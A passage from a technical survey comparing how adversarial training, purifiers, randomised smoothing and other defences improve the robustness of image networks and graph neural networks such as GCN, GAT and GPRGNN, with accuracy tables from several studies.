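*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) is the broadest comparison for people who fine-tune a pre-trained network. It covers 40 networks with 5 to 90 million weights, on six small datasets. After 50 passes of robust fine-tuning, a convolutional network did best on all six datasets, judged over clean images, three kinds of attack and common distortions such as blur. Among the smallest networks, hybrids of convolution and attention did best. Every network had the same computing budget for tuning its settings, so networks that are slow or hard to train had fewer attempts, which may have held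 back some transformers.

The best starting point also depended on how much fine-tuning followed. Networks that were already adversarially trained ranked highest when fine-tuning lasted only five passes or changed only the last layer. When it lasted 50 passes, the best of them ranked ninth.

### Defences that fit only one family

Adversarial training works on almost any network, although new attacks had to be developed before it could be used on graph transformers. Design changes are harder to transfer between architectures. A convolutional stem replaces a patch stem, so it doesn't help a network that already begins with overlapping filters. A width-to-depth rule for stages does not obviously apply to a ViT, whose blocks are all alike.

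Some GNN defences, such as Soft-Median-GDC and EvenNet, replace message passing itself. EvenNet uses only information from nodes an even number of steps away. Lee and Park tested both on Cora against the PR-BCD attack, which had full knowledge of the network and a budget of 50% of the edges at the test nodes. Soft-Median-GDC had 48.2% accuracy under attack, compared with 29.3% for a GCN, but its clean accuracy was 2 points lower than the GCN's. EvenNet had 35.6% accuracy under attack. Its clean accuracy was 2 points higher than the GCN's on Cora but 4.6 points lower on the arXiv graph.

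### Why some GNNs gain more from adversarial training

A GCN can learn which features matter, but not how much weight to give a node's neighbours when it averages them. Those weights depend only on how many neighbours each node has, so an attacker who adds edges changes them, and adversarial training can't change them back.

GPRGNN learns how to mix information from different distances, an approach called learnable diffusion. It first transforms each node's features with a small MLP, which gives a table H, and then computes

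output = softmax( γ₀H + γ₁LH + γ₂L²H + … + γ_K L^K H )

L is the matrix of a GCN's fixed averaging weights, so LᵏH is the result of k message-passing steps without further learned weights. Gosch and colleagues describe several networks as special cases of the formula. Setting γ₀ to 1 and all other coefficients to 0 gives an MLP that ignores the graph. A GCN layer uses only the one-step term. APPNP uses several terms, with coefficients fixed in advance. GPRGNN learns the γ values, so adversarial training can shift weight away from the distances that an attacker exploits.

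The earlier example of papers A, B and C shows the effect. B's own feature is +1, and the attacker adds a fake citation between A and C. Two plain message-passing steps give B 0.5 on the clean graph and 0.08 on the attacked one. With γ₀ = 0.5, γ₁ = 0.3 and γ₂ = 0.2, B gets

0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.75 on the clean graph

0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.08 ≈ 0.67 on the attacked graph

B's classification is now safe. Paper A is harder to protect because its own feature is 0, so its classification depends entirely on its neighbours. The model still classifies A as physics for any positive γ₁ and γ₂.

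The learned coefficients also show what kind of robustness a network has acquired. After ordinary training, GPRGNN mostly smoothed the graph, strengthening what neighbours have in common. After adversarial training with PR-BCD, it instead emphasised differences between neighbours. Training with LR-BCD, which limits the changes at each node, largely preserved the smoothing.

Networks with adjustable mixing gained more in Gosch and colleagues' tests on Citeseer, where the attacker could flip 25% of the edges at the test nodes. Self-training and adversarial training together added about 6 points for a GCN and 4 for APPNP, but 18 for GPRGNN. The graph attention network (GAT), which computes a separate weight for each neighbour from the features of the two nodes, gained 24 points.

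Sometimes the choice of architecture affects robustness more than adversarial training does. On WikiCS, a graph of Wikipedia articles, the same kind of attack left a normally trained GCN with 30.2% accuracy and a normally trained GPRGNN with 50.0%. Adversarial training added another 4 points to GPRGNN.

### One purifier, four GNNs

Lee and Park attached their purifier, GPR-GAE, to four GNNs on Cora. Each cell below shows clean accuracy, then accuracy under PR-BCD with a 50% budget. The attacker knows the whole system, including the purifier. The adversarially trained networks also used self-training, and the table shows the version that did better under this attack.

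| Network | Ordinary training | Self-training | Adversarial training | Ordinary training, with purifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 79.4% / 29.3% | 82.5% / 37.2% | 80.3% / 34.6% | 79.4% / 61.3% |
| GAT | 76.4% / 21.4% | 79.4% / 24.8% | 78.8% / 39.0% | 76.0% / 59.9% |
| GPRGNN | 81.4% / 33.1% | 81.1% / 36.8% | 79.5% / 48.5% | 81.6% / 64.2% |
| APPNP | 82.1% / 32.6% | 82.3% / 37.7% | 81.2% / 37.8% | 81.6% / 64.3% |

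Compared with self-training alone, adversarial training added 14 points of accuracy for GAT and 12 for GPRGNN, added nothing for APPNP, and lowered the GCN's accuracy by 2.6 points. An operator who must use a GCN therefore has little reason to choose adversarial training here.

The purifier, GPR-GAE, helps all four networks and brings their accuracies under attack within 4.4 points of each other, compared with 11.7 points after ordinary training and 13.9 after adversarial training. Each purified network keeps 77 to 79% of its clean accuracy. The results are probably so similar because GPR-GAE learns to repair the graph without using the classifier.

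A better classifier should then give a better purified system, and Lee and Park report that robustness tends to follow the classifier's clean accuracy. The table fits this, since GAT is lowest on both measures and APPNP and GPRGNN are highest. But accuracy under attack varied by 1 to 4 points between runs, and self-training raised the purified GCN's clean accuracy to 81.6% while its accuracy under attack stayed at about 61%.

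The purifier also works only with GNNs that accept weighted edges. A hosted model that takes only a list of edges would need each weight rounded to 0 or 1, which would probably protect it less well.

### Wrappers that depend on the model inside

The proof behind randomised smoothing holds for any classifier, but the method's usefulness varies across architectures far more than the purifier's does. Gosch and colleagues applied the same smoothing noise to six ordinarily trained GNNs on Citeseer. ChebNetII is another network with learnable diffusion.

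| Network | Clean accuracy without smoothing | Clean accuracy with smoothing | Correct and certified against three added edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | 68.4% | 24.3% | 0.0% |
| GCN | 72.0% | 38.3% | 1.7% |
| APPNP | 72.2% | 47.2% | 32.9% |
| GPRGNN | 74.2% | 56.2% | 44.1% |
| ChebNetII | 73.1% | 62.9% | 57.3% |
| Soft-Median-GDC | 72.9% | 63.5% | 62.0% |

Networks whose accuracies differ by less than 6 points on the clean graph differ by 39 points after smoothing. The smoothed accuracies are uncertain, by more than 11 points for the GCN, but this gap is too large to be due to chance. The certification procedure is still valid for a frozen GAT, but it doesn't certify any of the network's predictions.

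RobustCRF, which averages a GNN's output with its outputs on similar inputs, can also be applied without knowing the architecture. *Post-Hoc Robustness Enhancement in Graph Neural Networks with Conditional Random Fields* tests it on three GNNs that are already designed to be robust. RGCN represents each node as a normal distribution, GCORN uses orthonormal weight matrices, and NoisyGCN adds noise inside the network. All the attacks in this test change node features, so the results don't show how well these GNNs handle fake edges when combined with RobustCRF.

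Under the PGD attack on Cora, accuracy was 68.5% for RGCN, 73.3% for GCORN and 76.3% for NoisyGCN, which is about the same as a plain GCN. Adding RobustCRF barely changed these figures, so the choice of base network mattered far more.

The gains against random noise were larger but uneven. On Cora, RGCN gained 1.5 points and GCORN 0.9. NoisyGCN seemed to gain 2.5 points, to 81.07%, but the same figure is listed for this combination on clean data, so it may be a copying error. On Texas, the graph with 183 nodes, RobustCRF lowered RGCN's accuracy under PGD by 2.7 points and NoisyGCN's accuracy under random noise by 3, although results on this graph vary by 10 points or more between runs.

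How much an add-on helps an image network also depends on the base model. The activation filter MeanSparse, for example, gave uneven results on ImageNet. The differences were milder when Singh and colleagues gave adversarially trained networks larger images than they were trained on, without changing the weights. Eight networks gained between 0 and 2.2 points of clean accuracy and between 0.2 and 2.2 points of robust accuracy at 4/255. Isotropic ConvNeXt gained the most, and the ViT with a patch stem gained almost no robustness. Going from 224 to 256 pixels a side adds about 30% to the computation, and the gain shrinks as the attack gets stronger. At 8/255, the largest ConvNeXt gained 0.6 points with 256 pixels and lost 0.6 with 288.
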